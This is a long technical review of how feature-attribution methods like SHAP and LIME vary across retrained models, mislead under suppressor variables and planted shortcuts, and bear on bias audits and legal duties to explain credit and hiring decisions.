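Xiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. With 1,000 runs, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12 and the lowest of them 85th. With ten runs, it also ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest was 317th. SHAP scores from a single model put five in the top 12 and gave zero to the feature with the strongest true effect. Even ten runs were clearly better than one, but ranking the weakest features higher took many more.

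The formula can give low values to features that stand in for each other. Suppose each model uses only one of two such features, so each feature has a total score of $m$ in half the runs and zero in the other half. Each feature's scores then have a standard deviation of $m/2$, which gives a RoSHAP value of $0.5\times m^2/(m/2)=m$. A feature that scores about $m$ in every run, with a standard deviation of $0.1m$, has a value of $10m$. The two interchangeable features would rank far below it, although every model needs one of them. DASH would give each of the two an average of $m/2$, and this tie makes it easier to see that they belong together.

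### Whether a new model simply needs a new explanation

One reply to these results is that a new model ought to get a new explanation, which is right for questions about one particular model. If a lender retrains its model after a recession and income now matters more, an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. Caraker and colleagues accept that a model in use has a single reproducible ranking as long as nobody retrains it. Their result applies when someone retrains the model or an auditor compares several models.

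Xiang and colleagues trained models to distinguish two types of leukaemia from 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients. Models from three different splits of the data all classified their test patients perfectly, but the three highest-ranked genes differed substantially between models. Each list may correctly describe its own model, but a laboratory that wants to know which genes to study, rather than how one model works, still has no good reason to prefer one list to another.

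It also fails when a lender's stated reasons change but its decision does not. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three other features. They trained 25 models, and the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The paper does not report whether all 25 models refused these applicants, so in some cases the decision may have changed as well. The applicant with two large credit card bills is a clearer case, because both models give the same risk score. The new reason is true of the new model, but neither the applicant nor the decision has changed, so an applicant who took the reason as news about their finances would be mistaken.

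A change in the main reason matters more when it leads people to act differently. If the reason switches between income and existing debt, the advice changes, as it did for Alice. The advice is still to spend less on the card when the switch is between two months' bills on the same card.

The better explanation may also depend on when the applicant plans to reapply. Under the model $1.2x_1+0.8x_2$, lowering $x_1$ by one unit reduces the risk score by 1.2, and this model's own explanation is the better guide for an applicant who reapplies while it is in use. If the lender retrains first, the reduction could be 1.2 or 0.8, and the average over many models, 1.0, is the better forecast.

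## Tests against data whose generating process is known

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's managers discriminated against women. The auditor trains a model on ten years of hiring decisions, explains it with SHAP and finds that sex ranks among the most important features. This ranking describes the auditor's model, and it supports a claim of discrimination only if it also describes how the managers made their decisions.

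Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish model auditing, which checks or debugs a trained model, from scientific inquiry, which uses a model to learn about the world. For example, asking how a climate model's temperature forecast depends on carbon dioxide is auditing, while asking how carbon dioxide explains temperature is inquiry. By this definition, checking one bank's model is auditing, but making a claim about discrimination in lending or hiring is inquiry.

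Real records are a poor test of whether explanations can support inquiry because nobody knows the true effects in them, so researchers create data with effects they have chosen.

### Recovering known effects

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. In the 2026 version of the paper, they judge that 42.5% of the studies, and 16.1% of those in leading journals, treated the explanations as evidence about real outcomes.

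To test this practice, the researchers simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 records. Each outcome depended on the features, with random coefficients between −1 and 1. The datasets varied in the number of features (10, 20 or 30), squared terms (0, 5 or 10) and interactions between features (0, 5 or 10), and in the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1). For each dataset, they trained several types of model and explained the most accurate one.

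They scored the explanations in two ways. For direction, they changed one feature of a record, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the feature's attribution moved the same way as the true outcome. Leaving aside a special rule for negligible effects, the score for feature $j$ is

$$\rho_{\text{dir},j}=\frac{1}{|S|\,|\Delta|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb 1\bigl[\Delta e_j^{(i)}(\delta)\,\Delta Y_j^{(i)}(\delta)>0\bigr],$$

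where $S$ is the set of test records, $\Delta$ is the set of changes, and $\Delta e$ and $\Delta Y$ are the resulting movements in the attribution and the true outcome. For LIME, $\Delta e$ is the surrogate's coefficient times $\delta$. Guessing would score about 0.5. For strength, they ranked the features by average absolute attribution, applied the same explanation method to the true process, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

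Average scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both methods did badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing. A researcher with real data would not know the true effects, and so could not tell whether the method had done well or badly.

More accurate models had better explanations. Each increase of five percentage points in accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by about 0.10. But accuracy alone did not ensure consistent explanations. Wang and colleagues compared SHAP rankings across the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. On average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features.

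Correlation between features lowered the scores most. Squared terms and interactions also lowered them, while the number of features hardly mattered. Part of the effect of correlation arose because 27 of the 81 datasets had a correlation of 1, which made two features identical, so no method could recover their separate effects from the data.

When features interact, SHAP can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect even if the model has learned the generating process exactly. Suppose the true index is $x_1+x_1x_2$, and the features are independent with mean zero. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+\tfrac12x_1x_2$. For a person with $x_2=-1.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the true index by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value by 0.25.

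Increasing SHAP's reference sample from 500 to 2,000 records made no significant difference. It is unclear whether averaging SHAP scores over ten equally good models helps, because the paper's main text reports better direction scores and its appendix reports worse ones.

Disagreement between models was a more useful warning sign. When equally accurate models ranked the features similarly, the rankings were usually closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was a much weaker guide to whether the explanations had the direction of the features' effects right (0.33 and 0.22). Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the rankings (0.09 and 0.02).

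These tests were also easier than most real audits because the models received every feature that affected the outcome, and at most one pair of features was correlated. If a lender's records omit a cause of default, the explanations of all its models may be wrong in the same way.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

A suppressor variable has no statistical relation to the outcome but improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of sex when a disease is equally common in men and women but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them.

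Suppose the marker is 10 in healthy women and 13 in healthy men, and illness adds 2. Half of each sex is ill. No single cut-off on the marker separates ill people from healthy ones, because an ill woman has 12 and a healthy man has 13. A model that subtracts 3 from men's readings gives 10 for every healthy person and 12 for every ill one. The table shows the model's interventional SHAP scores when the reference sample contains the four types of patient in equal numbers.

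| Patient | Marker | Model's output | Score for marker | Score for sex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy woman | 10 | 10 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Ill woman | 12 | 12 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Healthy man | 13 | 10 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ill man | 15 | 12 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The average absolute score is 1.5 for both features, so sex appears to matter as much as the marker. For the ill woman, sex seems to be the whole reason for the diagnosis, and the marker seems to count against it. The explanation has perfect fidelity, even though sex is unrelated to the disease and the model's average output is 11 for both sexes.

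Wilming and colleagues tested how well explanation methods ignore suppressors. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. A signal that differed between the classes appeared on the left side of the image. A distracting pattern, unrelated to class, overlapped the signal in the upper left and also appeared alone in the upper right. The upper right acted as a suppressor because a linear classifier could use it to subtract the pattern from the upper left.

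They then measured the chance that a method scored a random signal pixel above a random pixel unrelated to class, where guessing would give 0.5. LIME's median stayed at around 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP, with a setting that accounts for correlated features, did moderately well. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and records the loss of accuracy, gave much more weight to the upper right of the image, which held only distraction, than to the lower left, which held only signal.

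A later paper derived the scores mathematically. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied two features whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ carries information about the class. The interventional SHAP scores for the best possible linear classifier are

$$\phi_1=\alpha x_1,\qquad \phi_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,\qquad \alpha=\Bigl(1+\frac{c^2s_1^2}{s_2^2}\Bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

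The suppressor's score is zero if the noise is uncorrelated. If $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance also give the suppressor a non-zero score.

Conditional SHAP values solve the problem only in some cases. They would give sex a score of zero in the disease example, because each marker level occurs in only one sex. But in the two-feature model, the suppressor's conditional score is usually nonzero and also depends on $x_1$.

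Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. The Pattern method uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for sex in the disease example. For a two-valued protected attribute that a share $p$ of people have, this covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average output between the groups, so an auditor who has already measured the demographic parity gap learns nothing new from it. Pattern can also give a non-zero score to a feature that the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

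A high score for a protected attribute does not by itself show whether the model's use of that attribute creates a disparity or removes one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, noting that the model may be removing the attribute's influence from other features. But its wording goes too far in saying that a high score does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" the attribute. In the disease example, changing the recorded sex changes the output by 3, so the model certainly uses it.

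### Planted signals

Another kind of test adds a false clue to real data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn the clue instead of the task.

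They also checked that the models had learned the clue by adding it to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They classed a model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every clue. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows why such a check matters. It describes a model with 100% accuracy that ignored the central features its designers had intended it to use and relied on ones in the corner.

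Adebayo and colleagues tested three families of methods. Feature attributions highlight pixels, concept activation measures a model's sensitivity to ideas that the user defines, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. All four attribution methods use the model's gradients, and none is LIME or SHAP. The table gives three measures of similarity between attribution maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. A value of 1 means the maps are identical.

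| Measure | Maps compared | A high value means | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method finds a known clue | 0.65–0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of an untagged image | The user gets no warning | 0.35–0.75 |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models' maps of a tagged image | The method may accuse a sound model | 0.51–0.68 |

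The attribution methods could find a visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, and they were unreliable for the blur. On untagged images, the maps from the two models differed for three of the four methods, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a user normally has only one model and can't make this comparison.

In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Among participants who were not warned about possible false clues, the median rating for spurious models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who were warned, only those shown concept activation explanations gave a median rating of 2.

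Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They criticised the similarity measures, on which heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection in one of their tests. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

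This makes an unqualified verdict of "ineffective" too strong. The finding is less useful to auditors, because they would need many comparison models with and without the suspected clue, so they would have to suspect it already.

Later tests have varied the strength of the clue and the type of data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. As the share rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch, as expected. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a failure in a similar test. Scores for real features should have fallen as a model relied less on those features and more on a planted shortcut. With one concept-based method, PCBM, they rose sharply on a dataset of faces when every training image carried the shortcut.

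*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) combines images and text. Planting a marker in the images raised the average share of attribution that went to the image from 39.6% to 74.9%. The researchers flagged predictions with unusual attributions, and at one threshold caught 81.0% of text shortcuts, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. Their method compares each case with a reference population, so it works best when shortcuts are rare, and a bias that affects most applicants would look normal.

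Researchers have also planted words in text. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they insert a known word, verify that the model uses it and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Adebayo and colleagues note that success in such tests depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. None of these experiments used tables of loan or job applicants, so their detection rates do not apply to a typical bias audit.

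### A fault of the method or of the reader

Defenders of SHAP and LIME can reply that the methods were built to describe models. If a model relies on a suppressor or a planted tag, the explanation should show it, and a reader who treats the score as a fact about the world is misusing it. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means, such as experiments or causal methods.

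The reply is fair to the methods, but it means the hiring auditor cannot use them as intended. Switching to conditional values, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, does not solve this, because those values still describe a trained model's output. Attributions also do not always answer questions about the model itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that a positive score does not generally mean that raising the feature raises the output. Querying the model many times can answer such questions reliably.

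Marx and colleagues try to make inquiry possible by measuring the uncertainty. They do not explain only the best-fitting model but consider every model that fits almost as well:

$$\mathcal F_\alpha=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L_n(f)\le\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}L_n(f')+2\varepsilon_n\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models, $L_n$ is the average error on $n$ training records, and $\varepsilon_n$ limits how far that error can differ from the error in the whole population. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set contains the true model, meaning the one that gives the correct probability of each outcome for any inputs. When it does, the range of explanations across the set includes the true model's explanation.

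Ordinary resampling offers no such guarantee. In one simulation, two features were highly correlated but only one affected the outcome. Marx and colleagues refitted a linear model to 100 subsamples, and the fitted models consistently understated the importance of the feature that affected the outcome. The intervals from Marx and colleagues' own method included the correct value. These intervals can be wide, though, and the guarantee assumes that the true model belongs to the class $\mathcal F$.

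Even the true model's explanation could mislead the hiring auditor. Suppose the company's written test understates women's ability by five points, but the managers judged ability correctly in interviews and based their decisions only on that. The records contain only test results, sex and decisions. The best model of those decisions adds five points to women's results, so SHAP gives sex a substantial score.

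## What the findings mean for bias audits

An auditor who examines a model in use has an advantage over the hiring auditor, because the model they are explaining makes the decisions. But asking whether such a model is biased combines four questions, and the data affect the answer to each differently.

| Question | Most direct evidence | Data that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Approval rates or average scores in each group | Who applied, and whose records the auditor has |
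| Does the model use the protected attribute? | The change in output when only that attribute changes | The records on which the auditor makes the change |
| Does the model use proxies? | The effect of features that differ between groups | Correlations in the population, encoding, and the sample or seed used in training |
| Why did the model refuse this person? | A comparison with other applicants, or changes that would reverse the decision | The reference sample, sampling noise, encoding and retraining |

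### Differences in outcomes

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit that measures only outcomes. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions have needed an independent audit done within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but it sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to explain the model. An employer can therefore comply without learning whether the tool uses sex or a proxy for it.

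Auditors often compare such ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Suppose a tool selects each person with a probability of 50%, and the measured rate for men is exactly 50%. In a sample of 20 women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time. But if the tool selected 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, it would pass with a ratio of 0.84, although the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest difference the sample could detect.

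Auditors also compare a model's accuracy between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently in groups whose data are distributed differently. For example, suppose some applicants have a 5% risk of default and the others a 40% risk. The most accurate model possible from these risks predicts that nobody will default, which is correct for 95% of the low-risk applicants and 60% of the others. If 80% of men and 50% of women are low-risk, its accuracy is 88% for men and 77.5% for women, even though it is equally accurate for men and women with the same risk. Weighting the records so that both groups have the same mix of risks would remove the difference. The paper suggests using such weighted evaluations alongside ordinary ones.

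Weighting does not fix records that omit people selectively. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women default, but a lender's files omit half of the women who repaid. The default rate for women in the files is then 33%. A model trained and tested on these files could match them perfectly and still overstate women's risk. The auditor could not detect this from the files without knowing why they were incomplete.

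The legal importance of unequal outcomes is also in dispute in the United States. Disparate-impact liability covers lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever the lender intended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has removed this liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two organisations sued on October 29, 2026 to stop this and other changes, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Where such claims are unavailable, a case depends more on whether the lender treated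 people differently because of a protected attribute. An auditor then has to find out what information the model uses, which is harder than comparing approval rates.

### Splitting a gap between features

Begley and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a demographic parity gap among a model's features. Suppose a model scores job applicants by multiplying their years of experience by 0.03 for men and 0.025 for women. Men average 10 years and women 8, so their average scores are 0.30 and 0.20, and the gap (women minus men) is −0.10.

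The method calculates what the gap would be if only some features kept each group's own values and the rest came from the whole population:

$$V(S)=E\bigl[f(X_S,X'_{\bar S})\mid\text{women}\bigr]-E\bigl[f(X_S,X'_{\bar S})\mid\text{men}\bigr].$$

$X_S$ holds the features that keep their group's values, and $X'_{\bar S}$ holds the others, drawn from everyone. If half of the applicants are women, the average experience is 9 years and the average multiplier is 0.0275. The calculation then has four parts:

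- With neither feature kept, the gap is 0.
- With only sex kept, it is (0.025 − 0.03) × 9 = −0.045.
- With only experience kept, it is 0.0275 × (8 − 10) = −0.055.
- With both kept, it is −0.10.

Sex therefore accounts for ½(−0.045) + ½(−0.10 + 0.055) = −0.045, and experience for the remaining −0.055. The result is the same for any proportion of women.

Now suppose the auditor tests the same model on a sample of younger applicants, in which men and women both average 4 years. The average score is 0.12 for men and 0.10 for women, so the gap is −0.02, and sex accounts for all of it. The amount due to sex falls by more than half, from −0.045 to −0.02, but its share of the gap rises from 45% to 100%.

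An auditor would therefore be wrong to report either figure as a measure of how strongly the model uses sex. The auditor could measure that by changing the recorded sex on individual applications while keeping experience the same. In both samples, changing it from male to female lowers the score by 0.005 for each year of experience.

The gap can also be zero while the model uses sex. If women average 12 years of experience and men 10, both groups have an average score of 0.30 because the contributions of sex (−0.055) and experience (+0.055) cancel. An outcome test would show no difference, although a woman would score lower than a man with the same experience. Begley and colleagues found a similar effect in a model they had corrected to reduce the gap on census income data. The contributions of marital status and other features almost exactly cancelled those of sex and family relationship.

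The reference population can change the split even when the people being compared stay the same. If the missing values for the earlier applicants with a gap of −0.10 are instead filled in from a separate population with equal numbers of men and women and an average of 4 years' experience, sex accounts for −0.0325 of the gap and experience for −0.0675. The split changes because the effect of experience depends on sex in this model. In a model that simply adds up its features, the reference would cancel out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

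Amri-Jouidel and colleagues provide statistical tests for contributions to unfairness, which help separate real contributions from sampling noise. These tests do not determine which population the auditor should study.

The split also ignores how features affect one another, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If women have less experience because employers refused to hire them in the past, part of the −0.055 attributed to experience also results from discrimination.

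Begley and colleagues suggest deciding whether a model should use a feature by comparing the feature's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy. In their original census model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and contributed heavily to the gap. This comparison is useful if the recorded outcomes are sound, but if they reflect past discrimination, a feature may improve accuracy by helping the model reproduce that discrimination.

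### Proxies and retrained models

The ranking theorem of Caraker and colleagues has a consequence for audits that look for proxies. Suppose an auditor flags a postcode as a proxy for race if it ranks above income, a feature the auditor considers legitimate. Let $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$ be the average importance of postcode and income across retrained models, and let $\sigma_{jk}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. If the two features are correlated and

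$$|\mu_j-\mu_k|<z\,\sigma_{jk},$$

where $z$ is a cut-off such as 1.96, their theorem puts the probability that an audit of one model flags the postcode at one half, apart from a small error. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half of the time.

The condition is too loose for that conclusion because it allows the average scores to differ by a full standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the more important feature would then rank first in 84% of models, and two audits would disagree 27% of the time. The probability is one half only when the features are equally important on average.

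Caraker and colleagues also report conflicting evidence about how much the features must differ for their order to become stable. In two simulations, both with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differed by 0.2, retrained models ordered the features differently 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

In their hypothetical example, a postcode bracket ranks third in one model and eighth after retraining with another seed. They conclude that the audit result depends on the seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute. But a new seed produces a new model, which may actually rely less on postcode, so the theorem is a reason to repeat an audit after retraining.

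A feature ranking is also a poor test for proxies. Postcode can rank below income and still lower the scores of everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood, or rank above income and affect racial groups similarly because they live in similar places. The auditor should measure how much postcode changes decisions and how postcodes differ between groups.

Caraker and colleagues calculate that if three protected attributes each have an unstable proxy, one audit has only a 12.5% chance of getting all three right. This figure assumes that the three results are independent and that each has a 50% chance of being right. Proxies for race, sex and age can overlap, so the true figure could be quite different.

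### Comparing explanations between groups

The equal-treatment test does not depend on ranking one feature above another. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, require the whole list of attribution scores to be statistically independent of the protected attribute $Z$:

$$\bigl(\phi_1(X),\ldots,\phi_d(X)\bigr)\perp Z.$$

A model that meets this requirement also has demographic parity. Its output is a constant plus the sum of the scores, so if the scores have the same joint distribution in each group, the output's distribution is also the same in each group. A model can have demographic parity without meeting the requirement, as in the earlier example of men and women with swapped ranges.

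As in the method for detecting changes in a population, the auditor trains a classifier on the scores. Here the classifier predicts each person's group, and the auditor checks on separate records whether it does better than chance.

Mougan and colleagues also show why checking the protected attribute's score is not enough. In their example, a model's output is $x_1$, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The protected attribute is $x_1^2$, so one group has the value 1 and the other has the value 4. Its score is zero with both interventional and conditional values. But if the company approves everyone whose output is above 1.5, it approves half of the group with the value 4 and nobody in the group with the value 1.

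Their test would miss this difference because they predicted group membership with logistic regression, which can only detect a tendency towards higher or lower scores. Here, the scores are −2 and 2 in one group and −1 and 1 in the other, so the AUROC is 0.5. A decision tree could separate the groups easily. An auditor should therefore try more than one type of classifier before concluding that a model passes.

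The procedure also leaves out the protected attribute's own score. If a model subtracts a fixed amount from every woman's output, and the other features are unrelated to sex, the remaining scores are the same for men and women. The classifier would find no difference between them, although comparing average outputs would reveal the penalty. When the model receives sex as an input, the auditor needs to check the effect of sex separately.

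The method did well in a simulation with three inputs, one of them correlated with the protected attribute. When the outcome did not depend on that input, the model learned to ignore it. The classifier trained on the scores then could not identify the groups, whereas classifiers trained on the raw inputs still could and would have raised a false alarm.

Mougan and colleagues also applied the test to census income data, comparing racial groups in pairs over 30 random splits. Classifiers distinguished the groups better from the scores than from the predictions. This is partly by construction, because the scores add up to the prediction and so contain more information. Education contributed strongly to the difference, and weekly working hours contributed less. These results show which inputs contribute to different treatment under this definition, but not whether a lender or employer has a good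 reason to use education.

The result depends on which people the auditor samples. A model that multiplies everyone's experience by 0.03 would fail if men had 10 years' experience on average and women 8, but would pass if both groups had the same distribution. The choice of reference sample matters less here than for an individual explanation. In a linear model with interventional values, changing the reference shifts everyone's score for a feature by the same amount, so the groups become no easier or harder to tell apart.

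### Legal duties to explain a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B entitles an applicant refused by a lender to specific reasons for that decision, including the principal ones. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the text quoted on BankersOnline.

The rules give lenders some choice about which group to compare an applicant with. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on these notices, describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit-scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

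Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. All applicants average 35 for income and 40 for credit history, so the applicant's largest shortfall is in income, at 15 points. Applicants who only just passed average 30 and 50, so against them the largest shortfall is in credit history, at 20 points. In a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP scores with the sign reversed. The lender can truthfully give either factor as the main reason for the rejection, depending on which reference population it uses.

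Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender that cites insufficient income in its notice after one training run and excessive debt relative to income after another. In their simulations, 20% of the stated reasons changed between models when the correlation was 0.3, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. A low correlation therefore did not guarantee stable reasons.

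One recommendation is to average over at least 25 models and tell the applicant that income and debt are jointly the main reasons for the refusal. That wording would be more stable, but the official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender used only one of those models to make the decision.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB also withdrew two of its circulars on these notices, a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the proper use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, so withdrawing the circulars did not end it.

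EU data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the law requires. The law became clearer in February 2025, when the court interpreted this right in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check.

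The court decided that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The company could explain to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

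Explaining which changes would alter a decision does not require a reference population, but it produces more than one answer. For each person in the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different sets of changes that would reverse the prediction. Fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed the same decision by another model.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires SHAP or LIME. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable attributions are among the known risks that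 Article 13 requires providers to disclose, but this is their reading of the law.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

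### Whether auditors should rely on explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan has little reason to help the applicant challenge the decision, yet it may choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Changing the reference data can move almost all of the attribution from one feature to another, so whoever chooses the data can make a protected attribute look unimportant.

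Two examples show how little an explanation may reveal. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed for a case where the models agreed. On breast cancer data, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels. These examples don't show how often such problems occur.

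To check whether a company's explanations match its model, an outside examiner must at least be able to submit cases to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanations are then redundant, because the examiner can test the decisions for discrimination directly. Access to the code and training data would help the examiner detect deliberate manipulation, but it would not show which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

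This is a strong argument against relying on explanations supplied by the company, but it does not rule out attributions the auditor calculates. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble an explanation method, provided the examiner designs and runs them. An auditor who finds a gap in a model with 300 inputs still has to decide which inputs to investigate. Attributions can supply a shortlist, which the auditor can check by changing those inputs and seeing whether the decisions change.

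Another advantage of Begley and colleagues' method is that its scores must add up to the demographic parity gap. A company can retrain its model to move contributions from one feature to another, but it cannot reduce their sum without reducing the gap itself. This protects only the total for the sample under study, so the auditor may still have an unsuitable sample or a misleading division of the total.

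Bordt and colleagues see more value in explanations when everyone shares a goal, as in debugging or scientific research. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend explanations in such a setting (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). They accept that an explanation may only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that it can still help doctors predict what the model will do and notice its mistakes.

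Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which highlighted images raised radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people's decisions worse, and they regard explanations as one aid among several.

Their defence applies only partly to audits. A radiologist and the maker of a diagnostic system both benefit from a correct diagnosis, while a bank may benefit if an auditor overlooks a problem. But a bank's internal auditors are in much the same position as the radiologist if they want to find faults before the model is used. They can use an explanation as a lead even if it would be weak evidence in a dispute with a customer.

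The studies by Begley and colleagues and by Mougan and colleagues used public datasets. They show that attributions can help locate a difference between groups, but they do not show how well the methods work when the company under investigation controls the model and the records.

### Safeguards

Auditors should start by testing outcomes directly. They can compare approval rates across groups, allowing for chance, and then change the protected attribute on real applications to see which decisions change. If the model does not receive that attribute, they can vary suspected proxies instead. Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of features that work together, while changing several can create impossible applicants. Any gaps in the records also affect outcome tests.

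For attributions, the auditor rather than the company should draw the reference sample and publish a description of it. No population is right for every question, so it is worth calculating the scores against more than one, such as all applicants and accepted applicants. If the company supplies the records, the auditor also needs to check who is missing from them.

Repeated runs show how much an explanation varies by chance, and this variation can change the main reason a person is given. The auditor should therefore report the range of each score and use a larger sample where the ranking of the scores keeps changing. Runs can agree even when the reference is unsuitable, as the results for K-Means summaries showed.

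If the company provides its training data and code, the auditor can also retrain the model with different seeds and samples. If a proxy is important in nearly all the resulting models, retraining again is unlikely to remove the problem. If its importance varies widely, the auditor should report that too. But retraining cannot replace examining the model in use.

A convenient grouping, such as one that merges White and Black people, can hide differences that other encodings reveal. The auditor should pass original records through the company's whole system and repeat the group comparisons with finer categories. The results will be noisier because finer categories contain fewer people, and changing the encoding can't restore details that the company never recorded.

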